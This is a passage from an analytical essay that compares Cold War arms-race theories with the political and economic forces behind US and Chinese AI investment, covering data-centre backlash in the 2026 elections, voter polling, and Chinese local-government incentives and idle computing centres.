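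James Lindsay tested the idea most thoroughly, in articles in 1990 and 1991 and in *Congress and Nuclear Weapons* (1991). He compared votes on strategic weapons and on Reagan's missile defence programme with the contracts that each state or district received. Most members voted in line with their other positions on defence. If local benefit had been decisive, liberals with a large contract at home would have voted for the weapon, and conservatives without one would have felt free to oppose it. Local benefits had a small effect, which can still matter when a vote is close.

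Such studies may underestimate local interests. Rockwell, which built the B-1, spread its subcontracts over 48 states, and when nearly every senator's state benefits, differences in benefit cannot explain much of the difference in votes. Voters in a district full of military plants may also elect a hawk, and some of the plants' influence will then appear as an effect of ideology in a statistical model. Rebecca Thorpe, in *The American Warfare State* (2014), found more evidence of local interest by looking at how heavily an area depends on military work. A plant matters more to a member of Congress from a rural district with few other employers than to one from a large city.

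Floor votes also don't reveal small favours. Davis (2014), in *Politics and Defense Capabilities*, describes a Texas congressman on the House Armed Services Committee who added $7.95 million in no-bid contracts over four years for a company with a branch in his district. One of these contracts, worth $2.6 million, was part of a $461 billion defence bill. Davis, a Marine Corps officer, argues that local jobs usually motivate such changes, whatever reason Congress gives. He trusts the Pentagon's own requests more than the history of the manned bomber justifies, but his example shows that local interest works best when it redirects a contract few other members care about, which adds almost nothing to total spending.

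### Why data centres are different

A weapons factory fits Snyder's pattern, in which the gains are concentrated and the burdens are widely shared. A data centre nearly reverses this pattern, because its gains go to customers and shareholders all over the world, while its neighbours live with the noise, the power lines and the demand for water.

Data centres also bring their neighbours few permanent jobs. When Meta announced its Louisiana data centre in December 2024, it promised at least 500 permanent jobs for an investment of $10 billion, or up to $20 million a job. Construction was to employ about 5,000 people at its peak, but only for a few years. Lockheed's plant in Georgia employed thousands of skilled workers for decades, so Senator Russell had a much better reason to protect it. The best local argument for accepting a data centre is often the property tax it pays, which can greatly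 increase a small county's revenue.

States have given up some tax revenue to attract data centres. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies, calculates that Texas's sales-tax exemption for data centres has a projected cost of nearly $3.3 billion (Ruddock 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). James Talarico, the senator-elect for Texas, has called for an end to the exemption. A community organizer in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters resented hearing there was no money for schools while data centres received billions.

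The cost of electricity is the more general grievance. Grid operators pay power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks, and customers pay for this through their bills. If data centres are expected to raise peak demand faster than companies can build plants, the price of this capacity rises for everyone on the grid. The independent market monitor for PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, attributed $9.3 billion of the cost of PJM's 2025–26 capacity auction to existing and expected data centres.

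Voters' support for data centres depends heavily on the effect on their electricity bills. In a Politico poll cited by RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37 per cent supported a new data centre in their area and 28 per cent opposed it. Support fell to 23 per cent if the centre would add $5 to the monthly electricity bill, and to 12 per cent if it would add $50. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey found that 49 per cent opposed new data centres in their area even when the question specified no increase in bills.

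On 3 November 2026, communities in at least ten states voted on 41 measures about data centres, and the industry lost 40 of them. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that 21 were in Ohio. Granville, Urbana and several other Ohio communities banned data centres outright, while Sunbury and three others banned those using more than 25 megawatts, far less than a large AI data centre needs. Some of the bans passed with more than 70 per cent of the vote.

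State politics moved the same way. Democrats won control of Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity prices, for the first time since 1996. The governors-elect of Georgia and Maine have called for a pause in data-centre construction. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, had urged her predecessor to impose a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions.

These votes came from places where opponents had organized, so a 40-to-1 record overstates national hostility. Ruddock also concedes that statewide races are rarely decided by one issue. A town that bans data centres may only move a project to the next county, and a moratorium promised in a campaign still has to pass a legislature. But developers need sites with power, and if several large states restricted construction at once, companies would face delays and higher costs that they could not avoid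 by building nearby.

Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, reports that Republicans in Congress average 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97, on Newsweek's scale from one (sceptic) to five (booster). The gap between the parties suggests that ideology may again predict national politicians' positions better than local investment does. However, the scores are Newsweek's own judgements, and a test like Lindsay's would need to compare them with where the data centres are.

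### Spending and the election calendar

The best-known evidence that presidents use military spending to help themselves in elections comes from Miroslav Nincic and Thomas Cusack's *The Political Economy of US Military Spending* (1979). They tried to explain yearly changes in American military spending from 1948 to 1976 without relying on Soviet behaviour. Their model allowed for war mobilization and included three domestic influences. Military orders could make up for weak private demand, organizations and communities that depended on military spending would press for more, and a president would want the resulting jobs and income to arrive before an election.

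The results supported this view. Apart from the effects of war, spending tended to rise before presidential elections and fall afterwards. Even if the election effect is real, it explains the timing of the buildup more than its size, because an increase before each election and an equal decrease after it cancel out over a four-year term.

The evidence for the cycle is also thin. The data covered only eight presidential elections, and large wartime increases came before two of them, in 1952 and 1968, so the estimate depends heavily on how well the model removes the effects of the Korean and Vietnam wars. Gary Zuk and Nancy Woodbury re-examined the question in 1986 and found little sign of an electoral cycle in defence spending. Congress settles most of a budget long before the money reaches workers, so it is difficult to time spending precisely to an election. Contract dates are easier to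 move, and Kenneth Mayer, in *The Political Economy of Defense Contracting* (1991), found signs that administrations hurried awards before elections.

AI investment does not follow the electoral calendar. The four largest American companies raised their capital expenditure sharply in 2025, the year after a presidential election, when an electoral cycle should have slowed it. This is unsurprising because the companies choose their own timing. Federal AI spending will be a better test, since an electoral cycle should raise it in 2027 and 2028 and lower it in 2029.

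### How much growth comes from AI

Nincic and Cusack's other idea, that governments value military spending because it supports demand, is easier to apply to AI. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of American economic growth in the first half of 2025, although it was about 4 per cent of the economy. Without it, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1 per cent. These categories include much that is not AI. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that AI-related investment contributed about 39 per cent of growth in the first three quarters of that year.

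Imports can greatly reduce the figure. If a company spends $100 on servers and $70 of that goes to factories in Taiwan and Mexico, investment rises by $100 but American output rises by only $30. Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs's chief economist, said in early 2026 that AI investment had added almost nothing to American growth in 2025 once imports were taken into account. Furman thought that without the AI boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other sectors make up perhaps half of the lost growth. The share of growth credited to AI therefore ranges from nearly all to nearly nothing, depending on the method.

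A government that believes the higher figures has a strong reason to keep the boom going, with or without competition from China. The tax law of July 2025, for example, lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the first year. At the 21 per cent corporate tax rate, a company that buys $100 million of servers saves $21 million in tax that year, instead of $4.2 million a year if it spread the deduction evenly over five years. The total saving is the same, but getting it earlier makes it cheaper to build quickly. The rule also applies to tractors and machine tools, so it looks much more like ordinary growth policy than a response to a rival.

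Trump has tied much of his economic record to the AI industry, but the political reward is doubtful. Voters do not seem to credit AI with growth, and many expect it to leave them with less work. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports an April Fox News poll in which 42 per cent said that AI mostly hurt the national economy and 27 per cent said that it helped. When asked about job creation, 56 per cent said that AI hurt and 21 per cent said that it helped.

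### Polls on speed, safety and China

Voters mostly want slower AI development. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought it was developing too quickly. About eight in ten respondents thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half thought the same about competing with China.

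CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 47 per cent chose slowing down and 30 per cent said that companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Eighty-six per cent supported independent safety standards, even if they slowed development.

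That question did not mention China, and opinion can differ when one does. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll from December 2025 in which eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (Swartz, 2026) found in April that a majority supported stricter regulation even if the United States lost its lead as a result. But a Politico poll in September, summarised in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), found Americans split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and possibly fall behind. Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead.

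The wording probably explains much of the difference, because "careful" is more attractive than "fall behind". The China argument therefore seems to weaken support for restraint without reversing it, and it works best on people who already support the president. None of these polls measures how much a voter would give up for slower AI, or whether the issue would change a vote. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI and the rest were almost evenly divided between the two, so neither party could yet count on gaining from the issue.

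Trump's language on AI risk shifted during the autumn. The Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (September 2026) reports that in September he used that word for fears that AI would destroy humanity. He announced the Super Intelligence Force three weeks later. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026) quotes him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026) reports that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

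Sixty-seven per cent of adults disapproved of how Trump handled AI, which gave him an electoral reason to soften his tone. Warnings from AI companies could also explain the change. His statements about AI's risks changed much more than his proposals for addressing them.

### Which way elections now push

Electoral politics probably reduces American AI investment, mainly by making data centres harder to build, but the effect is recent and still small. The largest companies raised their spending throughout 2026 while opposition was growing, and federal tax policy continues to favour them. Local restrictions will first delay projects or push them to other states or countries, so the effect may not appear in national totals for some time.

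The elections may have a larger effect on military AI. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). Most of the money the Pentagon wants for autonomous weapons still depends on a reconciliation bill, which Republicans could pass without Democratic votes only until the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats might still fund some of the drones through the ordinary budget, where legislators with factories in their districts would have the usual reasons to support the spending. If Congress does not approve the money, a change of party control there will have cut the buildup without any change in China.

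In American elections, the rivalry with China has mainly reduced pressure from voters to slow the AI buildup. Without it, Trump would lose his main argument against slowing down, and voters who worry about falling behind would have less reason to hesitate about a slowdown. Some of the investment that companies began for commercial reasons may therefore still depend on the rivalry, which helps hold off rules that would slow them.

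## Internal drivers of China's AI investment

Scholars built the domestic-structure explanation mainly on American evidence. Its usual actors are armed services that lobby Congress, arms makers that can go bankrupt and legislators who face voters. China has no close equivalent of these, though it has powerful provinces, indebted cities and officials who want promotion. The explanation may therefore fail for Chinese AI projects, such as a data centre in Guizhou, even if it works for American weapons programmes such as the B-1 bomber.

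### What changed when the theory reached the Soviet Union

*Why the Soviets Buy the Weapons They Do* (Evangelista 1984) reviewed three books that disagreed about the causes of the Soviet buildup. Berman and Baker treated Soviet missiles mainly as a response to Western threats. Andrew Cockburn blamed bureaucratic politics and a Soviet military-industrial complex. David Holloway gave weight to both explanations.

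The SS-20, a mobile missile that the Soviet Union began to deploy in the 1970s, fitted all these accounts. It could counter the nuclear forces of both NATO and China, it replaced old missiles, and its designers could reuse parts of a longer-range missile. Evangelista called this a problem of overdetermination, meaning more than enough causes to explain the decision.

To choose between them, he used a framework Kurth had published in 1971. According to Evangelista's later summary, Kurth distinguished changes in the number of weapons, the invention of new ones, the renovation of old ones and the redistribution of resources. He linked these to bureaucratic politics, bureaucratic routine, alliances between officials and companies, and the economic system. Evangelista found that the causes of Soviet decisions were "generally the opposite" of those Kurth had found for American ones.

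The contrast is clearest for new weapons. In the United States, ideas for them tended to come from lower levels. Evangelista's *Innovation and the Arms Race* describes a Soviet process in which superiors stifled such ideas, although laboratories did some preparatory research. The Soviet leadership acted when a foreign development alarmed it, mobilising resources and then moving to mass production.

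Competition with the rival superpower was therefore closer to being the original cause of the Soviet programmes than of the American ones, which it was often used to justify later. Evidence that American programmes had internal causes is thus a poor guide to a more centralised state. Even in the Soviet Union, however, internal pressure mattered at the last stage, if the Pentagon's 1995 study was right that the number of weapons built depended mainly on the defence industry's need for continuous production.

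Evangelista explained the difference between the United States and the Soviet Union by the strength of the state relative to society. By that standard China should resemble the Soviet Union, because the Communist Party controls the largest banks, the land and the careers of officials. But Chinese provinces and cities manage much more of the economy than Soviet regions did, and Yang and Zhang point out that the leading AI firms are private. China seems closest to a mixture of the two, in which the centre chooses the goal and lower levels compete for the projects. That competition can make a buildup larger than the leaders wanted.

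### From a national goal to a local data centre

The central government begins the process by setting a broad goal. Its 2017 AI plan, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces to a wider strategy for finding new sources of growth, called for a core AI industry worth RMB 150 billion by 2020, RMB 400 billion by 2025 and RMB 1 trillion by 2030. The plan gave much less detail on how to reach these targets. Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, argues that the central government keeps such goals vague on purpose, so that local governments can adapt them to their own interests.

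Ministries then compete to interpret the goal. The state planner, the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator all wanted control of AI policy. The 2017 plan put its implementation office in the science ministry, which gave that ministry influence over research that others had steered. Some observers therefore saw the plan as partly the ministry's bid for authority, similar to the bureaucratic behaviour Halperin described in Washington.

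Provinces set their own numerical targets for the goal, and they tend to set them too high. Zeng added up the targets that 11 provincial governments had set for their core AI industries in 2020 and got RMB 344 billion, more than twice the national target. Shanghai's and Sichuan's targets alone would have been enough to meet it. One widely cited estimate put the industry's actual size at RMB 57 billion in 2019.

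Officials have career reasons to promise so much. The party appoints provincial and city leaders from above and moves them every few years. Li and Zhou (2005) found that provincial leaders whose economies grew faster between 1979 and 1995 were more likely to win promotion. Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012) found, by contrast, that connections to senior leaders helped people rise in the party's Central Committee and that growth did not. Landry, Lü and Duan (2018) found that economic performance mattered more at the lower levels of government, which could explain why officials in counties and small cities also want data centres.

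The disagreement matters for explaining AI investment because an official who wants growth would drop AI if another industry offered more of it, whereas one who wants to please Xi Jinping would keep building as long as Xi called AI a priority. Both motives are domestic for the official, but in the second case the buildup depends on why Xi cares about AI, and his reason might be competition with the United States.

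Local governments also need money. Their income from selling land-use rights fell from about RMB 8.7 trillion in 2021 to RMB 4.9 trillion in 2024 as the property market slumped. *盛松成：地方政府布局AI应避免“重投资、轻消费”* (Sheng, Wang and Long, 2026), an article in a Chinese financial newspaper, reports that many local governments now hope AI infrastructure can replace property as a source of growth and revenue.

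AI data centres may do little to support local economies. A centre with a thousand AI chips needs only a few dozen staff, and it doesn't create demand for furniture and household appliances as new housing does. But construction raises local investment figures immediately, while the losses come later. If a mayor serves four years and a data centre takes two to build, the mayor may have left office before the lack of customers becomes a problem.

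### Guidance funds, bonds and vouchers

Government guidance funds turn these ambitions into investment. A city might put RMB 200 million into a RMB 1 billion fund, with state banks, state-owned companies and private investors supplying the rest. In return, the fund usually has to invest some multiple of the city's contribution locally. If the multiple is 1.5, local projects must receive RMB 300 million. A company that wants money from several cities may therefore have to open an office or factory in each, even if one large site would be more efficient.

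In January 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, told local governments not to set up investment funds to lure companies. It also encouraged them to lower or drop local-investment requirements.

Cities can also borrow to build. Sheng and colleagues report that in December 2024 the State Council allowed special local bonds to supply the initial capital for computing equipment, and raised the share of bond money that a province could use as initial capital from 25 to 30 per cent. Some places also subsidise customers by giving companies vouchers to spend on computing. Shenzhen offered RMB 129 million in vouchers and Beijing RMB 100 million.

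Cheng (2025) finds that local governments mostly use financial support, rather than orders and penalties, to align AI companies with the central government's goals. This gives the companies some freedom to bargain. A company that can choose among several cities can ask each for cheaper land or a larger subsidy, much as American data-centre developers do with states.

The subsidies also reward companies for claiming to do AI. According to a Deloitte report that Zeng cites, "90% or even 99%" of Chinese AI companies were fake. That range looks more like a guess than a count, but it still suggests that official counts of AI companies in a province are unreliable.

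### How much of the 2017 plan came from Beijing

Zeng argues that the State Council's July 2017 AI plan mostly recognised and enlarged what provinces and companies were already doing, though many foreign analysts treated it as the start of a coordinated national effort to beat the United States. Ten provincial governments issued 11 AI plans in 2015, and seven issued nine in 2016. When the national plan came out, 14 of China's 31 provincial-level governments already had an AI plan.

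All 14 later issued further plans. Many continued earlier programmes under a new name, which let local leaders seek central support for work they had already begun. Private companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had also invested in AI because they expected to profit. In Zeng's account, most of the people involved had little awareness of geopolitics.

Some of the provinces that acted before the 2017 national plan may have been following earlier central government documents. Made in China 2025, the national industrial strategy of May 2015, was about intelligent manufacturing, as was Guangdong's plan, one of Zeng's main examples. Four central agencies also published a three-year AI plan in May 2016. The dates show that the Chinese buildup began before the 2017 plan, but they are weaker evidence that it began without prompting from Beijing.

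Later events support Zeng better. Financing for Chinese AI companies fell from RMB 148 billion in 2018 to RMB 97 billion in 2019, and 336 technology start-ups closed that year. The government had declared AI a national priority only two years earlier, but it could not, or at least did not, keep investors from leaving.

Zeng's article dates from 2020, before the American chip controls of 2022 and the boom that followed ChatGPT. The central government has since become more involved, so his account is a better guide to how the buildup started than to who directs it now.

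### Idle computing centres and crowded markets

The current boom in data centre construction began in 2022 with Eastern Data, Western Computing, a central government project to build data centres in western provinces, where power is cheap, to serve customers in the east. Reuters (2025) reviewed procurement documents and found that state investment in such centres rose from RMB 2.4 billion in 2023 to RMB 24.7 billion in 2024. Over the 18 months to July 2025, officials cancelled more than 100 projects, compared with 11 in all of 2023.

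Many of the finished centres have few customers. Four sources told Reuters that the centres used only 20 to 30 per cent of their capacity. TechRadar, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that up to 80 per cent of new capacity stood idle, while Sheng and colleagues put average utilisation at 30 per cent. These estimates are similar, but they may not be independent and do not all measure the same thing. In one eastern city, a centre had filled fewer than half its racks and used less than 40 per cent of the servers in them, so less than a fifth of its planned capacity was in use.

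A project manager told Reuters that investors and local governments built data centres without considering demand because they expected the government and state-owned firms to become customers. Distance has also kept many centres in western China from meeting the project's target of sending data with delays of no more than 20 milliseconds. Spare capacity is difficult to combine because some centres use Nvidia chips and others use incompatible Huawei chips.

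China can therefore have idle data centres and a shortage of useful computing power at the same time, because Alibaba cannot easily train a large model on a few hundred chips in each of 50 small cities. This dispersal is also evidence against the idle centres being a deliberate reserve for a contest with the United States, since a planner who wanted a reserve would have put the chips in a few large clusters.

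The waste is better evidence of how the system works than of how large the Chinese buildup is. The RMB 24.7 billion that Reuters found for 2024 is only about a third of what Alibaba spent in the second quarter of 2026. But Reuters counted only projects in procurement records, so the total may be higher, and Sheng and colleagues put governments and their financing companies at about 35 per cent of investors in AI computing centres.

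Large models and humanoid robots are similarly crowded fields. Outlook Weekly, a state magazine, reports that Shanghai alone has released more than 150 large models. In March 2026 Jiangsu's governor told the national legislature that the province had 66 large models and more than 1,500 AI companies, according to a story carried by WDEZ, an American radio station. Governors evidently think these totals will impress Beijing. In November 2025 the state planner warned that China had more than 150 makers of humanoid robots, many with very similar products.

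Some duplication can be useful. Dozens of companies trying similar ideas may find a good one faster than a single state laboratory would, and intense competition lowers prices for users. China's electric-car industry went through a similar phase and produced some strong exporters. Even a chatbot company that fails leaves behind skills and software. Duplicating data centres is less useful, because empty ones leave behind debt and chips that lose most of their value within a few years.

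### Beijing's attempts at restraint

The central government has tried to slow the local boom. In early 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planner, began a nationwide assessment of data centres. Reuters reports that it tightened checks on projects planned after 20 March and banned local governments from taking part in small ones. New projects would need a signed agreement to sell computing power and a minimum rate of use. The industry ministry also began work on a national cloud service to sell spare capacity, and aims to connect public computing centres across the country by 2028.

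That July, Xi complained to a meeting on urban development that new projects were always in AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025) quotes him asking, "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" The party's main newspaper put the remarks on its front page, so local officials almost certainly saw them.

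Local governments do not seem to have changed course much. *China's 31 Provinces to Advance Differentiated AI Development* (People's Daily, 2026) found that the new five-year plans of the 31 provinces mention AI more than 1,400 times in total. Twenty-three provinces plan to improve their computing infrastructure, and nine support general-purpose large models. An official of the state planner again warned against "disorderly competition and blind expansion". *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes towns and counties winning data-centre investment from some major cities.

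Guizhou, a poor and hilly south-western province, illustrates the difficulty. The Straits Times' *China’s AI ambitions hum in Guizhou’s hills* (2026) reports that local people have seen better jobs and infrastructure, but that researchers think data centres bring limited economic benefits. The province keeps building despite high local debt. Its cool weather and renewable power give it a better case for data centres than most places, and the central government encouraged it to build them.

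Beijing's targets have also rewarded quantity. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* reports that the national plan for 2021–2023 called for the number of server racks to grow by 20 per cent a year. Local officials can point to a national target if they build too much, but may look disloyal or lazy if they build too little. Sheng and colleagues therefore want Beijing to judge local governments on how much computing power people use, and to stop new approvals wherever utilisation falls below 40 per cent.

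Better information may make restraint easier. In September 2026 the industry ministry said it could now monitor computing power nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). If the planner can see which data centres are empty, it needs to rely less on provinces' reports. China Mobile, a state-owned telecom operator, is also building far larger data-centre parks, so control of the buildup may be moving from small cities to central state companies.

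### The aims of AI Plus and the five-year plan

The central government has set out its aims for AI mainly in two documents, the AI Plus initiative, which the State Council published in August 2025, and the 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature approved in March 2026. AI Plus covers science, industry, consumption, public wellbeing, governance and international cooperation. It calls for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The five-year plan covers 2026 to 2030 and includes AI among the technologies that should raise productivity.

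Most of the stated aims would make sense if the United States did not exist.

| Aim | How AI is meant to help | Without an American rival |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Robots, software and faster research | Would remain |
| New growth | AI industries that replace some of the investment lost in property | Would remain |
| Ageing | Care for old people and automation of scarce labour | Would remain |
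| Social control | Surveillance, censorship and policing | Would mostly remain |
| Self-reliance | Chinese chips, software and models | Would be much weaker |
| International influence | Standards and open models that other countries adopt | Would partly remain |

Provincial plans suggest that the economic aims are sincere. Anhui wants an AI model for its car industry, Henan wants to use AI in museums and tourist resorts, and Ningxia plans a training dataset for its wine industry. Military competition would be a poor explanation for Ningxia's dataset, though officials may be using AI as a fashionable label for ordinary development projects.

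Kyle Chan, a China specialist, told Brookings that Chinese policymakers are "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". They take AI very seriously as a technology to use in factories, hospitals and government offices, as they did earlier with computers and the internet. The similarity to those campaigns suggests that technological momentum would have produced a large Chinese programme in any case.

Population ageing is also a serious problem that long predates the current rivalry. At the end of 2024, China had 310 million people aged 60 or over, 22 per cent of the population. Automation could help a shrinking workforce produce more, but Sheng and colleagues worry that it could also weaken demand if workers who lose their jobs spend less. A government that cared only about growth at home might therefore spend less on data centres and more on households.

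Social control is a purely domestic motive that can increase demand for AI. Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) found in *AI-tocracy* that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after local unrest, and that the purchases reduced later protests. The companies that won these contracts then developed more software, including for commercial customers. Some scholars think that access to government data gives such companies a further advantage, but Cheng finds that legal and institutional barriers restrict the sharing of this data and that companies often have reasons to prefer other data.

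Self-reliance is the aim most clearly tied to rivalry with another country, and American export controls have made it more urgent. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi called for tax policy, public spending and government procurement to support AI, according to a translation by Georgetown University's CSET. China's proposed national data-centre network would use 80 per cent home-grown technology, according to *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026).

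A data centre can therefore have a domestic purpose and still cost more because of the rivalry. Suppose that Chinese chips do 60 per cent as much work per yuan as foreign ones, and that 80 per cent of a chip budget must go to Chinese suppliers. The budget then buys only 68 per cent as much computing power as it would if spent entirely on foreign chips, so the government would have to spend about 47 per cent more to get the same amount. The 60 per cent figure is an assumption, but the example shows that the rivalry could raise spending considerably even on computing for a hospital or a car factory.

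China's pursuit of international influence is partly an internal driver and partly a response to rivalry with the United States. Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin, in *Strategic technology competition revisited*, explain China's efforts to set AI standards by their place in its national system of innovation. A standard that suits Chinese companies is commercially valuable in any market, but Beijing probably values it more if the alternative is American.

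### Companies and the armed forces

Private companies make most of the large investments and have strong commercial reasons to do so. Before the Lunar New Year of 2026, Alibaba announced RMB 3 billion in promotions for its Qwen chatbot, Tencent RMB 1 billion for Yuanbao, and Baidu RMB 500 million for its assistant. The companies were competing for users in China, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT. Like Amazon and Microsoft, Chinese cloud companies also need computing power to keep their business customers.

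Chinese AI companies still compete commercially with American ones abroad. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, told Brookings that some American firms use Chinese open models because they cost about 5 per cent as much as American ones. National pride may matter too. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that China should contribute to technological progress instead of always following others. Profit or pride can lead a Chinese company to try to beat OpenAI without instruction from the government.

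The armed forces also want AI, and procurement records give some evidence of what they buy. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou examined 2,857 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and research institutes with military ties remained the leading suppliers. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts were from outside the traditional defence sector, and about two-thirds of these newcomers had been founded since 2010.

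This could be the start of a wider Chinese military-industrial complex, because many new companies now have a reason to want more military spending. It does not yet resemble the American system Kurth described. Because the work is spread over hundreds of suppliers, few are as important as Lockheed's plant was in Georgia, and the government can easily let a small software firm fail.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), also from CSET, used the armed forces' published requests for proposals, which show what they want before anyone supplies it. The requests include systems for command decisions, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. Many of these would be useful mainly against a technically advanced opponent, so rivalry with the United States and its allies probably explains more of this spending than of spending on civilian AI. However, both studies use public records, which are unlikely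 to include the most sensitive programmes.

Military officials have private interests as well. Li Shangfu, who had run the department that buys weapons, lost his post as defence minister in October 2023, and the party later expelled him for corruption. If suppliers paid bribes for contracts, some military purchases had causes unrelated to any foreign threat. The case also shows that Chinese generals are less protected against political leaders than the American armed services are, so they have a harder time defending a budget that Xi does not want.

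### The case that security comes first

Some analysts think the economic language hides a security competition, or is at least secondary to one. China Brief (2025) reports that the leadership presented AI as a strategic source of national power in October 2018, when Xi held a Politburo study session on it. Zeng quotes Xi calling AI an "important strategic handhold" in global technological competition. Edelman thinks the idea of a race is "more baked into the dynamic in China" than in the United States. The Foundation for American Innovation's *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* calls Beijing's desire for AI leadership "beyond dispute".

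Evidence about local motives cannot settle whether domestic politics or rivalry with the United States drives China's AI investment. A mayor who knows nothing about geopolitics may build a data centre because Beijing rewards mayors for building them, and Beijing may offer the reward because it fears the United States. Xi's complaint in July 2025 is consistent with this reading, since he questioned whether every province should develop AI but not whether China should.

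Chinese leaders have long regarded the economy as the foundation of national power, so they can want economic growth partly to compete with the United States. Zeng also connects growth to power, but concludes that growth comes first because China has to build a strong AI economy before it can have any geopolitical influence from AI.

Comparing AI with other industries favours the domestic explanation for how China invests. Chinese provinces also rushed into solar panels, where military rivalry was at most a minor concern, and the result was the same duplication and losses. Sheng and colleagues cite that experience as a warning for AI. A security motive is therefore not needed to explain the local rush into AI. It could still explain why the central government supports AI more strongly or for longer than it supported other industries, but comparing local behaviour would not show this.

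The evidence about the central leadership's motives is very poor. The Politburo publishes summaries of its meetings, but outsiders rarely see what its members argued about. Reuters relied on anonymous sources for the utilisation figures and much of its account of the state planner's review. Local governments inflate their achievements, and scholars who criticise waste have their own reasons to choose the worst examples.

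Public plans are also written for an audience, which makes them unreliable evidence of leaders' motives. A plan that tells 31 provinces to develop AI will emphasise growth because that is what provincial officials can deliver. Leaders who wanted to avoid alarming Washington would also emphasise growth. Speeches about global competition are no more reliable, because a leader can use a foreign rival to discipline officials at home.

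The government's spending choices are better evidence. The government has accepted higher costs and weaker performance to use Chinese chips, which is difficult to explain by growth alone, and the reported 80 per cent rule would extend that choice to a national network. By contrast, subsidised chatbots for tourists and half-empty data centres in remote counties do very little for China's security, and provinces were seeking such projects before the chip controls began.

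## Where each country does respond to the other

Beijing's willingness to pay for weaker Chinese chips is one sign that the rivalry affects what the two countries spend. Four episodes between 2016 and 2025 also suggest this. In each, one country introduced a new policy or investment shortly after an event in the other. The action-reaction explanation predicts this order, but the country that moved second may have already planned its move or had other reasons for it.

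### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game invented in China. The White House published two reports on AI that October, one of which noted that China had overtaken the United States in journal articles on deep learning, the technique behind AlphaGo. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat China's Ke Jie, the world's top player, while the Chinese authorities blocked live coverage (Axios, 2017). China's State Council published its national AI plan that July.

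Two professors who advised the government and helped to shape the plan told the New York Times that the matches had spurred politicians to invest in AI, according to the Washington defence think tank CNAS (2017). Their testimony is valuable because outsiders rarely hear how Chinese leaders make such decisions, though AI professors may be inclined to favour an account in which AI impressed people. The American reports probably mattered too. In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Jeffrey Ding cites evidence that China used American AI strategy as a reference point.

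But much of the planning had begun earlier. The government's Internet Plus guidelines of July 2015 listed AI among 11 priorities, and the three-year plan of May 2016 aimed for an AI market of roughly RMB 100 billion. In March 2017, two months before Ke Jie lost, the science minister said that officials were drafting the national plan. If either match influenced the national plan, it was more likely Lee's.

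South Korea's reaction suggests that AlphaGo could lead a government to invest in AI for reasons unrelated to rivalry. Within days of Lee's defeat, Seoul promised 1 trillion won (about $860 million) for AI over five years. South Korea is an American ally, so it is unlikely to have been arming against the United States. A government that invests because AlphaGo showed what AI could do is following the technological imperative.

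The analysts who translated China's AI plan into English disagreed about its purpose. In *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers treated it as a product of ordinary development planning, while Paul Triolo and Graham Webster saw it as an attempt by a declining science bureaucracy to stay relevant. Elsa Kania thought Chinese leaders regarded AI as a core part of international competition.

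An immediate effect on spending is hard to find. The plan's target for 2020 implied that the core AI industry would grow tenfold in three years, but it had no overall budget. China's share of the world's equity investment in AI reached 48 per cent in 2017, according to the Carnegie Endowment, but the plan came out only in July of that year. The American example probably made the plan more ambitious, and perhaps led China to publish it earlier, but China would very likely have had an AI plan anyway.

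### From the Chinese plan to the American policy turn

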